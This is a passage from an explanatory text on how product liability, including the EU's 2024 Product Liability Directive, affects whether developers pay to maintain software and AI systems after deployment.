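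Liability changes the share of the loss that a developer bears. If the law raised the team's share from 30% to 40%, the team would count the loss as 111, and the upkeep would be worth paying for. Any share above 36% would be enough. This is hard to achieve when a failure has a long and hidden history, because an injured person would have to connect the injury to, say, a camera that moved two years earlier. A startup may also have closed by then, and one with few assets has little to lose from a large claim.

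The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for harm that results from the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which should help people who cannot otherwise find out what went wrong inside a system. The directive covers injuries, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a business could not use it to recover money lost by relying on a bad model. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will take some years of cases to show whether developers maintain their systems better as a result.
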